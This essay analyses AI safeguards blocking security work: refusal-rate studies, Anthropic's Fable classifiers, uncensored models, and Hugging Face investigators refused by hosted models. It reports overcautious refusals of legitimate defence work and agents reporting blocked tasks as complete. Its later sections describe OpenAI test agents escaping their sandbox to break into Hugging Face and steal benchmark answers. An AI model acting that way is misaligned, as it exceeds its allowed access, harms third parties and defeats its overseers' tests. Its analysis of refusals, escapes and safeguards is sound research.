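Kindo also argues that strict limits push criminals toward underground tools that nobody monitors, such as FraudGPT. FraudGPT is a poor example. When Cisco Talos tried to get access, the login details didn't work, and the seller then asked for cryptocurrency to pay for a way past the login page. The researchers concluded that he had no working product. The argument also counts against Kindo, which says it would prefer criminals to use mainstream services, where some oversight is possible. By that reasoning, publishing a capable security model for anyone to run privately makes the problem worse.

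The remaining argument, that skilled users should control a model's settings, is the most persuasive. Kindo proposes a "research mode" for verified security researchers and rules that vary by team within a company. The research mode is a form of trusted access and doesn't require an uncensored model.

The article ends with an offer for customers to run WhiteRabbitNeo on Kindo's platform, which adds "enterprise-grade controls". Kindo is therefore selling a restricted system in which the customer sets the restrictions. That may be a sensible purchase, but "uncensored" describes only the model inside the system.

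### The "woke AI" order

In American politics, complaints about what AI models won't say have mostly been about ideology. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It cites an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, and another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires truthful answers to requests for facts or analysis, and "ideological neutrality" forbids developers to build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

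The order covers only government purchasing and says the federal government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. It doesn't mention security refusals or use the word "censorship". Critics used that word against the order itself. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) described the order as encouraging technology companies to censor their chatbots and compared it with China's state-led approach.

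The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules that December. A footnote in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) exempts models that agencies obtain under a free, open-source licence, though agencies should still check them before use. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance in May on putting the principles into all new solicitations and orders for language models. A federal analyst might argue that a model breaches the truth-seeking principle if it won't explain a published software flaw. That argument would be much harder to make if the model refused to write an exploit, because the analyst wouldn't be asking for facts or analysis.

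Kindo seems to share the vocabulary of this dispute without drawing on the dispute itself. Manoske, Kato and Vann were all using the language of censorship before Trump signed the order. Six days after he signed it, Kindo (2025) announced the Deep Hat name in a press release, which would have been an easy place to mention the order. The release doesn't mention it or call the model uncensored. On the later Deep Hat page, Kindo complains that censored models refuse offensive and investigative work, but doesn't mention politics.

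Hartford's 2023 post had already linked political bias with unwanted refusals. Kindo kept his term "uncensored" but dropped his complaint about liberals. Some buyers may still associate the term with that complaint, but evidence that a model leans left would not show whether it blocks too much security work.

### Testing the word on two requests

Researchers don't agree on what "censorship" means either. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) treats it as refusal with "political or institutional dimensions". *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) defines it almost as broadly as Kindo does, as restricting or suppressing outputs that somebody considers harmful. But its experiment was about politics. It analysed 156,486 answers from models made in the West, China and Russia to "Tell me about" requests naming a political figure,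 in the six official languages of the United Nations.

A writer for TAICO's *WhiteRabbitNeo* asked Claude for a reverse shell, which is attack code that makes a target computer connect back to the attacker and take commands. Claude refused, but the WhiteRabbitNeo model wrote one.

Whether a refusal counts as censorship may depend on who imposes the restriction. Chinese rules require generative AI to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", so a Chinese company that limits answers about politicians may be carrying out state policy. Noels and colleagues found that models' refusals and omissions were mostly tailored to the provider's home audience. Claude's refusal to write a reverse shell, by contrast, reflected a company's own policy. State and company policy aren't always easy to separate. Fable 5, for instance, came back from the US export controls with a stricter security classifier. People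 also commonly describe publishers and social networks as censoring, so private ownership doesn't settle the question.

The political question asks for information, while the reverse shell request asks the model to build something. Someone refused a reverse shell can still write one, read about them or publish one. Kindo's article lists "Help me write a computer virus" and "How do I pick a lock?" together as questions a censored model will decline, but only the lock question asks for knowledge. Many security requests also ask for knowledge. The analyst who asked Claude Code which files a worm searched wanted facts about an attack, and blocking that question is closer to censorship than refusing to build the worm.

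Withholding work can also be censorship. Suppose a model wrote campaign speeches for one party and refused to write them for the other. Most people would object because it favoured a viewpoint, even though it was only declining work. The executive order's example about images is a complaint of this kind. A refusal to write a reverse shell differs from the political case most clearly because it doesn't depend on the user's opinions.

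People who are refused attack code by one model clearly have alternatives. 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and March 2026, and other people had repackaged each of them 2.4 times on average. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598, but that figure includes repackaged copies and models that nobody had trained to refuse in the first place. When a vendor calls refusals censorship and sells a model that doesn't refuse, its own product is one of these alternatives.

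But the alternatives may be much worse. The largest group of models in the 10a Labs collection had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. TAICO's writer called WhiteRabbitNeo's reverse shell "very simplistic", and Vann says version 3 solved 5% of the challenges in Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Larger open-weight models have improved a lot since, so a refusal hinders a well-equipped team less than it did. Somebody asking about a politician can also try another model, preferably from another country, which is why Noels and colleagues want models from a wider range of places.

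**Whether the user can see and appeal the decision.** Noels and colleagues distinguish "hard" censorship, where a model openly refuses, from "soft" censorship, where its answer omits something important. They looked for soft censorship by checking whether a model omitted what most other models mentioned, which would miss anything all the models left out. Soft censorship is more troubling because the reader doesn't know to look elsewhere. Claude's refusal was at least visible, unlike the hidden limits on AI development work that Anthropic agreed to disclose in June 2026.

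Kindo complains, fairly, that users who get a refusal often can't tell whether they broke a rule, tripped a keyword filter or met some other failure. Providers let customers appeal suspensions and apply for trusted access, but neither process has someone review a single refused request. Federal users now have something closer to a complaints procedure. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, agencies must let them report outputs that violate the two principles, and ExecutiveGov reports that agencies must ask vendors for their acceptable-use policies and a way to give feedback. These rules were written to address ideological bias, and they don't give private security teams the same right.

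### The best case on each side

The case for calling security refusals censorship is based on the power of the few companies that supply the strongest models. People increasingly rely on these models for information. The companies write the rules, disclose little about how their classifiers work, and may not give a blocked user a reason or a review. That user may not care whether a company or a government withheld the information. Noels and colleagues ask who decides what counts as harmful, and "with what legitimacy or mandate". No electorate or court gave Anthropic or OpenAI a mandate to decide which facts about malware an analyst may have.

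Hartford's argument from ownership is also strong when a model runs on his own machine, where he can reasonably object to its maker still deciding what it will do. With a hosted model, the same argument favors the provider, who owns the computer.

Refusing a security request is arguably not censorship. A programmer who declines to write an exploit for a stranger hasn't censored the stranger, who can still write it or hire someone else. A hosted provider is in a similar position because it would be making the exploit itself, for someone it usually can't identify. Under Hartford's model card for Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, users are responsible for whatever they do with the model, as they would be with a knife or a car. A provider that produces attack code on request can't as easily leave all the responsibility with the customer. Trusted access also gives approved users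 some of the material refused to others, which suggests that the provider objects more to the recipient than to the content.

The case against calling the refusal censorship is clearly stronger for the reverse shell, because the provider declined a job, said so, and left the user other ways to get it done. There is a reasonable case for the word when models refuse the analyst's question about the worm, particularly if the strongest models all refuse and none explains why. But "false positive" is still a more useful description, because it raises the question of how often the safeguard blocks legitimate requests and whether the provider could reduce that. "Censorship" suggests that the provider had no right to decide at all, which needs a separate argument.

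## How often do safeguards block legitimate security work?

The rate varies widely by type of work and by model. In one detailed study, three models from 2024 refused about one in eight requests from students defending computers in a contest, and more than four in ten requests of one kind. Anthropic's launch figure for Claude Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, is a poor guide to the rate for security work because it covers all users.

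### A count from a student contest

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Each conversation consisted of one request and one answer. The researchers, from the data and testing company Scale AI, treated every request as legitimate because the contest is a sanctioned defensive exercise. On that assumption, every refusal is a false positive.

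The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often, at 19.5%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o at 10.2% and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 at 6.6%. Rates differed much more by type of request:

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (changing a machine's settings to make it harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
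| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| Containing attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Containing no attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| User claims to be authorised | 21.8% |
| User makes no such claim | 11.6% |

The result on authorisation is the strangest, since users presumably say they have permission in order to get help. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the claim may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate it with attackers, who often make it falsely. A model can't check a claim typed into a request, so ignoring it would be reasonable. Counting it against the user makes sense only if attackers make the claim more often than defenders do, and the study included no attackers for comparison.

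### How far to trust the 12.2%

All three models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence of what a security team would encounter today. The study also has problems that would matter whichever models it tested.

The researchers used a program that counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase on a list. The list included "I can't help" but also warnings such as "potentially malicious", so an answer that fully explained a suspicious file and called it potentially malicious would count as a refusal. Such answers are most likely in malware analysis, which has the second-highest refusal rate in the table.

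It also isn't entirely clear what the 12.2% total includes, because the paper and a post on the company's blog contradict each other. According to the paper, the total combines flat refusals, deflections and help too vague to use. The post, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), describes the same figure as "outright refusal" and says that vague answers would push it higher.

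Three of the researchers checked the program by reading 200 answers themselves. The program had marked 50% of these as refusals, and the researchers marked 35%. The sample doesn't mirror the full data, where the program marked only 12.2% as refusals. Reducing the 12.2% in the same proportion, to about 8.5%, would therefore not give a reliable estimate.

The program and the people disagreed on 40 of the 200 sampled answers, or 20%. Since the program marked 100 as refusals and the people marked 70, the program must have raised 35 false alarms and missed 5 real refusals. If the researchers drew half the sample from answers the program had marked and half from the rest, the same error rates in the full data would mean about 189 real refusals among the 291 marked answers and about 105 among the 2,099 unmarked ones. The total would be 294, or 12.3%, almost exactly the published figure. The paper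 calls the sample random, so this is only one possibility, but it means the published rates aren't necessarily the "upper bounds" that Campbell and colleagues consider them to be.

The comparison between tasks is less reliable than the total. Another program sorted requests by keyword and put each in the first category it matched, checking malware analysis first and log analysis last. A request to search a log for traces of malware therefore counted as malware analysis. Only requests that matched none of the other seven categories could count as log analysis, which helps explain why the models refused none of them. The number of requests in each category isn't given in the paper's text. When the researchers tried to predict refusals from the category alone, they did barely better than guessing, so the categories with high refusal rates may be small.

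### Which results are only correlations

Campbell and colleagues compared requests containing at least one of eleven attack-related words with requests containing none. They describe the two groups as "semantically equivalent", but they did not match the requests in pairs. People who write "exploit" may be asking for riskier things, so the difference in refusal rates (30.5% versus 11.2%) doesn't show that the words cause the refusals.

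Vocabulary also can't explain most of the refusals. The published rates imply that only about 118 requests contained any of the eleven words, and that the models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 or so refusals, nearly nine in ten, involved requests with none of the words. Campbell and colleagues found that a statistical model given the overall meaning of a request predicted refusals well. Given one refused request and one answered request, it would rank the refused one higher about 83% of the time, compared with 57% for a model given only information about attack words and claims of authorisation. This shows that the AI models tend to refuse similar requests, but not which features of those requests lead to refusal.

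The difference between models is also hard to interpret. The 2,390 conversations don't divide evenly among the three models, so the models can't all have answered the same set of requests, and Claude may have received harder ones.

The study includes an experiment on authorisation as well as a correlation. The researchers had requests reworded to remove the claim of authorisation while keeping the technical content, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is the study's only evidence about causes, and it is weak. The rates imply about 135 requests, so refusals fell from around 30 to just under 20. The paper also describes the reworded requests as ones the models had refused. If the researchers reran only those, the rate could only fall, and some refusals would have disappeared anyway because a model's answers vary between attempts. Rerunning the same requests unchanged would have shown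 how many.

The highest refusal rate in the paper, 50%, is for requests that contain both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation. It seems to be based on about ten requests, five of which the models refused.

Some of the refusals may not have been mistakes. In the paper's example, Llama refused to write a tool that tries default passwords on every web application on a network. The request was for training people for a contest, which is legitimate, but the tool is for attacking, and a provider might refuse to write one for a stranger as a matter of policy.

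Campbell and colleagues also set out to compare each team's refusal rate with its contest score, but they report no result. That comparison would have come closest so far to measuring the "safety penalty" that Bianco describes. The refusal rate alone doesn't measure it, because a refusal may delay a team by an hour or only by the few seconds it takes to ask again.

### What tests of 2026 models add

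In the more recent log test by Cisco Talos, Fable's safeguards blocked most early attempts at a task much like log analysis, the only category in which the 2024 models refused nothing. But 31 attempts at one task don't show how often safeguards block log analysis in general.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, is the company's account of its own product. It reports that the safeguards deliberately block nearly all offensive security work. The classifiers intervened in all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability. When they intervene, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over, so Fable 5.1 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

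The security company Gray Swan also tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, using an automated attacker that asked for information on 100 harmful subjects and 100 dual-use ones. The attacker got useful information on only two subjects, both dual-use. This is evidence of strong safeguards, as Anthropic reports, but an authorised penetration tester who asked about the same dual-use subjects would probably do no better, and would have to apply for trusted access or use a different model.

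For defensive work, Anthropic sampled security-related conversations with two older Claude models and had an AI model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. This is a closer measure of what defenders lose than the session average. However, the AI model decided what counted as defensive by interpreting Anthropic's own policy, and the sample leaves out anyone who had already stopped using Claude.

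The system card also reports much lower refusal rates for harmless requests on sensitive subjects, 0% through Anthropic's developer interface and 0.34% on its website. These figures are easy to misapply because Anthropic ran the test without the classifiers, so they cover only refusals by the model itself. They suggest that most unwanted blocking with Fable 5.1 comes from the classifiers around the model, whereas Campbell and colleagues counted refusals in the models' own words.

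Kelly reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of technical tasks done by typing commands, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. The test isn't specifically about security, so the five-point gap suggests that the safeguards also interfere with ordinary technical work, though probably not very often.

### What "under 5% of sessions" counts

Anthropic's launch figure counts sessions in which a classifier flagged something related to security, biology and chemistry, or distillation. It includes both correct and mistaken flags.

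A false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the safeguard blocks. Anthropic's figure doesn't separate legitimate requests from others, so the rate can't be calculated from it.

Some of the press confused the fallback rate with the false-positive rate. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, wrote that "the trade-off is false positives" and then gave the company's fallback figure, which could lead readers to confuse the two. The website Tech Jack Solutions treated the 5% as a false-positive rate, though it sensibly warned that a rate that looks small overall can be high for one team's work. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* strays furthest from the original, because Anthropic did not admit this. The article does list real complaints, including a bug report that Fable 5 wouldn't help edit the résumé of an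 application security architect.

The published figure could overstate or understate how often safeguards block legitimate security work. Some of the flags were correct, so the share of sessions with a mistaken flag must be lower than the published figure. A session also counts as flagged even if only one of its hundred requests was flagged, so blocking looks more common than it would if Anthropic counted requests. But for people who do security work all day, the rate could be many times higher than the average.

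Suppose that 2% of all sessions are security work. Even if the safeguards flagged every one of those, they would add only two percentage points to the overall rate, which could still be under 5%. The published average is therefore compatible with a security team that hardly ever triggers the safeguards and with one that triggers them in every session. This conclusion depends on the 2%, which is an invented figure. If security work made up 10% of sessions, an overall rate under 5% would mean that the safeguards flagged fewer than half of the security sessions.

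An average block rate can hide large differences between users in different fields. One example from outside security work is a June 2026 test published at seconds0.pages.dev, in which Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice questions (36%) from a standard set of exam questions. They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

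The test's author describes the biology result as a misfire, but Anthropic says it intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so much of that result was policy. Biology blocks probably account for a good part of the under-5% figure, which means security blocks account for less of it.

### Smaller numbers that describe other safeguards

Cunningham and colleagues reported the often-quoted figure of 0.05% for their weapons classifier, so it doesn't measure how often safeguards block security work. They measured it in December 2025, about six months before Fable 5 existed, while running the classifier in the background as a trial on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

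*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) gives an even smaller figure. Anthropic estimated that its limits on frontier AI development would affect 0.03% of traffic. The article also quotes Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, calling Fable 5's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". That is only an opinion, but he had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

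*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a 1% false-positive rate for Fable 5. The rate is for a system that asks Claude, after it has answered, whether the conversation looked harmful. The system helps Anthropic's staff find misuse and doesn't block answers. The rate also treats a stronger classifier's verdict as correct, so it measures disagreement between two automated systems.

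Anthropic has changed how it uses the term "false positive". Its August post on biology used the term for low-risk requests inside its deliberate safety margin. The system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Under this definition, blocking an authorised penetration tester does not count as a false positive, although the tester and most of the vendors who complain about safeguards would call it one. A company can therefore report fewer false positives without any change for the users who complain most.

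### Are the blocks becoming rarer?

The launch figure soon went out of date. The stricter classifier that Anthropic added in July 2026 flagged more harmless requests, but later changes went the other way:

| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 biology classifier, August 2026 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Roughly 60% fewer security interventions per session for some users |
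| Fable 5.2, November 2026, compared with Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer security blocks, 40% fewer biology blocks and 55% fewer overall |

The figure for Fable 5.1 comes from Axios, and those for Fable 5.2 come from Pogorelec, who was reporting Anthropic's early tests on its own apps and coding tools. If both reductions applied in full, a team that had met a block in 50 of every 100 security sessions would have met one in 20 after the first reduction and in 8 after the second. A team that started at 5 would have ended at less than 1. Without a starting rate for security work, we can't tell from the percentages which of these teams is typical.

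Blocks fell by about 55% overall with Fable 5.2. If security and biology accounted for nearly all blocks, a fall of that size implies that about three-quarters of the blocks under Fable 5.1 concerned security. The published percentages are approximate, so the true share could be noticeably higher or lower. Still, security users were probably meeting more blocks than biologists by the autumn, which may not have been true in June.

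As with the biology classifier, part of the fall in security blocks may come from looser rules. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began allowing searches for vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to search. Kelly nevertheless reports the change as 60% fewer false positives. Blocks also become rarer when users stop asking security questions or take them to another model.

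Safeguards sometimes change before anyone can measure them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its launch triggered a fallback. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally.

These deployment figures all come from Anthropic, so they can't show whether OpenAI's or Google's safeguards block more legitimate work or less. The Talos test suggests that at least one OpenAI model blocks less on one task. Campbell and colleagues' results suggest the same, but for models that are two years old.

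### When an agent makes the requests

A person who gets a refusal can ask again or do the job by hand. An agent may have more trouble, because one refused step can stop everything that depends on it.

If a model refused each step of a task independently 12.2% of the time, the chance of getting through 20 steps without a refusal would be 0.878^20, or about 7%. With Llama's refusal rate of 6.6%, the chance rises to about 26%, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 19.5%, it falls to about 1%.

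But refusals are unlikely to be independent. The steps of one task share a subject, a vocabulary and usually a conversation, so a model that refuses one step will probably refuse others. Campbell and colleagues found that refusals cluster among similar requests. On average, the models refused 32.7% of the ten requests most similar to a refused one, compared with 12.3% of the ten most similar to an answered one. At the extreme, a model that refused every step of some tasks and no step of the rest could refuse 12.2% of steps overall while nearly 88% of tasks met no refusals. With some clustering, the true share of tasks that meet no refusals would lie between 7% and 88%.

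The steps in a task also differ in how likely they are to trigger a safeguard. An agent investigating a break-in spends much of its time listing files and reading logs, which may never trigger one. A few steps involve the malware itself, and these may trigger one nearly every time. The average refusal rate is a poor guide to whether the agent can finish such a task, because that depends on getting past the few sensitive steps. A classifier that reads the whole conversation may also become more likely to flag these steps as evidence of an attack builds up.

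Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent can't reword a refused request and may fail silently, reporting a task as complete when it isn't. Whether this happens depends on how the developer built the agent. According to the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic uses fallback automatically in its apps, but its main interface for developers blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason that software can read. A developer can use that reason to retry the step or call in a person, or can turn on fallback; otherwise, the agent stops at the first block.

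## What happened when Hugging Face's investigators were refused?

In July 2026, Hugging Face asked hosted AI models to help analyse a break-in, and the models refused much of the work. Its staff finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines. Three of the four vendor texts discussed earlier rely on this case, but not all of them describe it as Hugging Face did.

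### The break-in

The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which models must find software flaws and write exploits for them. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model has solved 198 of the tasks, and that these were a major reason the agents looked for other ways to get the answers. The agents escaped their isolated environment, guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions, and broke in to get them.

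Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reprints the company's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions the agents took over four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. They spent the first part of that time on other companies' systems. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that handle its datasets), gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seem to relate to the test.

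### The refusals and the switch

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before anyone knew who was behind it. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to an AI system that sorts security alerts. The investigators then wanted to use AI agents to read the whole log of the attack, put events in order, find traces that would identify the attacker, list the passwords and keys it had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

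Hugging Face's investigators first tried hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. The company first named the models on 27 July, in its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). They were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the safeguards treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one.

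Most of these refusals look like false positives, since Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 classify such work as benign. But a thief who wanted to use the stolen keys could have submitted an identical file. *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, a wire story reposted by teiss, adds that attackers in recent breaches had got models to help them by posing as defenders, which makes AI companies wary of loosening the limits.

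Fable 5 can pass a flagged request to an older Opus model, but that probably wouldn't have helped Hugging Face's investigators, who were getting refusals from Opus too. They were also using Fable soon after it returned from suspension with a stricter security classifier. Anthropic has since reported that far fewer requests are blocked, so a responder with the same log might get further today.

The investigators switched to Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2 and used it to decipher most of the instructions that the agents had encrypted. Hugging Face wrote that its AI analysis did in hours "what would usually take days". This seems to compare the work with ordinary investigation, in which people do most of the reading. It doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was faster or better than Claude would have been if Claude had cooperated.

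The analysis did not settle everything. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed. He says the log was full of the agents' monologues and test code that looked like rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). Hugging Face's staff couldn't tell this code from real rootkits, so they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies.

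Hugging Face says a second benefit of running its own model was that no attacker data or stolen credentials left its systems. This can only be true of the work done with GLM-5.2. The investigators had presumably already sent part of the log to an outside provider in the blocked requests, since a provider has to receive a request before it can block it. Keeping such data in-house is a good reason to start with a self-run model, even if hosted models never refused anything.

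### Did the refusals delay the response?

Bianco writes in Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* that the switch to GLM-5.2 "delayed their response". A week later, the Cisco Talos newsletter attributed the delay to the refusal. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention a delay, and neither do the passages of the timeline that Schneier and Forlini quote. Hugging Face claimed instead that its analysis had let it "match the adversary's speed".

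The refusals probably caused some delay. A failed attempt takes time, and Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a model "vetted and ready before an incident", which suggests that its own was not. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday at the earliest, the failed attempts, the switch and the first analysis all took place between Monday and Thursday, which limits the delay to a few days.

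The last action in the log is from 14:14 UTC on the Monday, so the attacker may have been gone before the investigators were first refused. Lee writes that they switched "mid-incident", but an incident response continues long after the intruder has left. Delay still matters at that stage because stolen passwords and keys keep working until someone cancels them.

A more ordinary alerting failure seems to have delayed Hugging Face at least as much as the refusals did. According to noze, the company's systems did not raise the priority of the alerts as they should have, so nobody assembled the full picture while the attack was running. The agents had been inside since Saturday, when Hugging Face's animated replay of the attack shows activity spiking. The company's list of repairs includes a change that gets serious alerts to a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". Vendors who use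 the case to show how refusals hurt defenders leave this out, perhaps because a weekend alerting gap has nothing to do with AI safeguards.

### How the story changed

Hugging Face ended its account of the refusals by writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing that experience with the providers. Four days later its chief executive, Clem Delangue, gave an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, told the story to newsletter readers that month in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026).

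| Account | How it describes the refusal | What it adds | What happens to the disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Providers' safeguards blocked requests to hosted models | Nothing (the original account) | States it |
| Delangue, in Forlini | Defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code | The risk of a flagged account; not having to ask "anyone's permission" | Absent |
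| Bianco, for Cisco Talos | One "primary cloud LLM" refused | The delay; the word "primary" | Absent, though Bianco accepts safeguards in ordinary business use |
| WWT | Hosted models refused | Credit to the switch for turning days into hours | The author makes a separate case for refusals |
| Zenity | Commercial services refused | GLM-5.2 as "the only way to read the evidence"; slowed defenders | Repeated with approval |
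| Ng | Closed models failed because of their guardrails; later in the letter, one hosted model refused | A charge that AI companies stoke fear to win favourable regulation | Absent, though Ng says guardrails "do have a place" |

Of the five retellings, only Zenity's includes the disclaimer from Hugging Face, the victim, which warned against using the case this way. Bianco and Ng each say something milder in their own words, so it would be unfair to accuse either of wanting no safeguards, but neither mentions Hugging Face's warning.

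Accounts also differ on how many models refused. Hugging Face wrote of "models" and "providers", but Bianco describes a single model refusing, and Ng first mentions "other closed models" and then describes only one. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* instead broadens the claim, describing "mainstream Western models" as reportedly unable to process the data "at all". The timeline has two Anthropic models refusing a large part of the work, which is weak evidence about Western models in general. In Talos's own log test a few weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, completed every round, so another hosted model might have been able to do Hugging Face's analysis.

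Some press reports gave GLM-5.2 a bigger role than Hugging Face did. In Hugging Face's account, the model analysed the log. Forlini's first article and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) say it helped detect the attack. The headline of Shen (2026), *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, credits it with containing the attack (Zhipu is another name for Z.AI). Hugging Face contained the attack by closing the flaws, rebuilding machines and cancelling credentials. By October, EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) had placed the model's work after containment, which fits the company's account better.

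Ng's omission matters most to the argument. He says the case reverses the story that closed models with strong guardrails protect people from dangerous open ones, because here a closed model attacked and an open one helped the defence. He doesn't mention, as Bianco does, that OpenAI had reduced the attacking models' refusals for the test. The attack is a poor example of guardrails failing, since the main ones were off.

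Hugging Face has a commercial interest here because its business is hosting open models. Forlini notes that Delangue had already opposed American policies that would restrict them. On 20 July the company's site carried *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide to running an open model for cyber defence that urges every corporate security team to act on the lesson "right now". Delangue made the strongest statement in a post on X, quoted by teiss, saying that all defenders need "more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones!" The post is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer his company had just published. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, used the case to argue against limits on American models.

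Hugging Face's interest in the matter is a reason to discount its conclusions more than the facts it reported. It was admitting to an embarrassing breach, and at first it didn't name the company whose models had refused, though a firm trying to damage a rival might have. The evidence for the refusals is mainly Hugging Face's own account, but that account matches Talos's experience with Fable on a similar task.

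### Would trusted access have helped?

OpenAI (2026) said in a statement of 21 July that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme. The programme already existed, so Hugging Face could perhaps have joined earlier, but it evidently wasn't a member when the agents broke in. Membership would have given the investigators another hosted model to try, though it would not have changed how Anthropic's models behaved.

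Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention whether the company had applied to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, the relevant scheme for Anthropic's models. Approval might have made Opus more helpful, but Fable still blocked requests from Talos's approved account.

Lee concludes that "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." This is persuasive for a team that applies for an exception during an attack, when it can't wait for a provider to check its identity. It is less persuasive for a team that gets approval and tests its typical requests in advance. Such a team may still be blocked during an attack, which is the best reason to have a second model ready. Hugging Face could set one up within days because it has the hardware and its business is working with open models. A company without either would have had to read the log largely by hand, and Hugging Face's comparison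 of "hours" with "days" roughly indicates how much longer that could take.

Vectra AI's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* presents OpenAI's remedy as ironic because trusted access offers "the same reduced-refusal setup that started the incident". The two setups are less alike than this suggests. OpenAI's test agents ran without the classifiers that guard its public models, and without the usual instructions and automatic review. Approved customers get looser limits, but OpenAI tells them to expect some blocks.

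### The safeguards that were switched off

The models behind the attack were an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards reduced. Hugging Face had wrongly supposed in its disclosure that the attacker was using either a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an open-weight model without any. It was right that the attacker operated under no usage policy, but that was because OpenAI had lifted the restrictions to measure what the models could do. Ordinary criminals had no access to the prototype, so the case can't show how free criminals are from such restrictions.

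The incident does show what AI models may do when little restrains them. The programmer and writer Willison (2026) concluded from the timeline that the best models, "unencumbered by additional guardrails", will find an exploit if one exists. OpenAI was relying on the isolated environment to contain them. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* criticises the company for trusting that environment while pushing the models to defeat obstacles.

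OpenAI later checked whether the safeguards on its public products would have made a difference. It reports that its classifiers would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, agents attacked systems outside their task less than 1% as often when they ran with the instructions and software of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have caught most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments.

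The classifier result is less reassuring than it sounds. ExploitGym tasks require writing exploits, so a classifier that blocks exploit-writing would have stopped the test OpenAI had assigned along with the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had a similar problem when safeguards that reacted to attack code blocked them from studying it. The Codex instructions and the action review address what an agent does to other people's systems. Such safeguards might have restrained OpenAI's agents, and they would have been much less likely to stop an investigator from reading a log.

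## Do attackers really work without safeguards?

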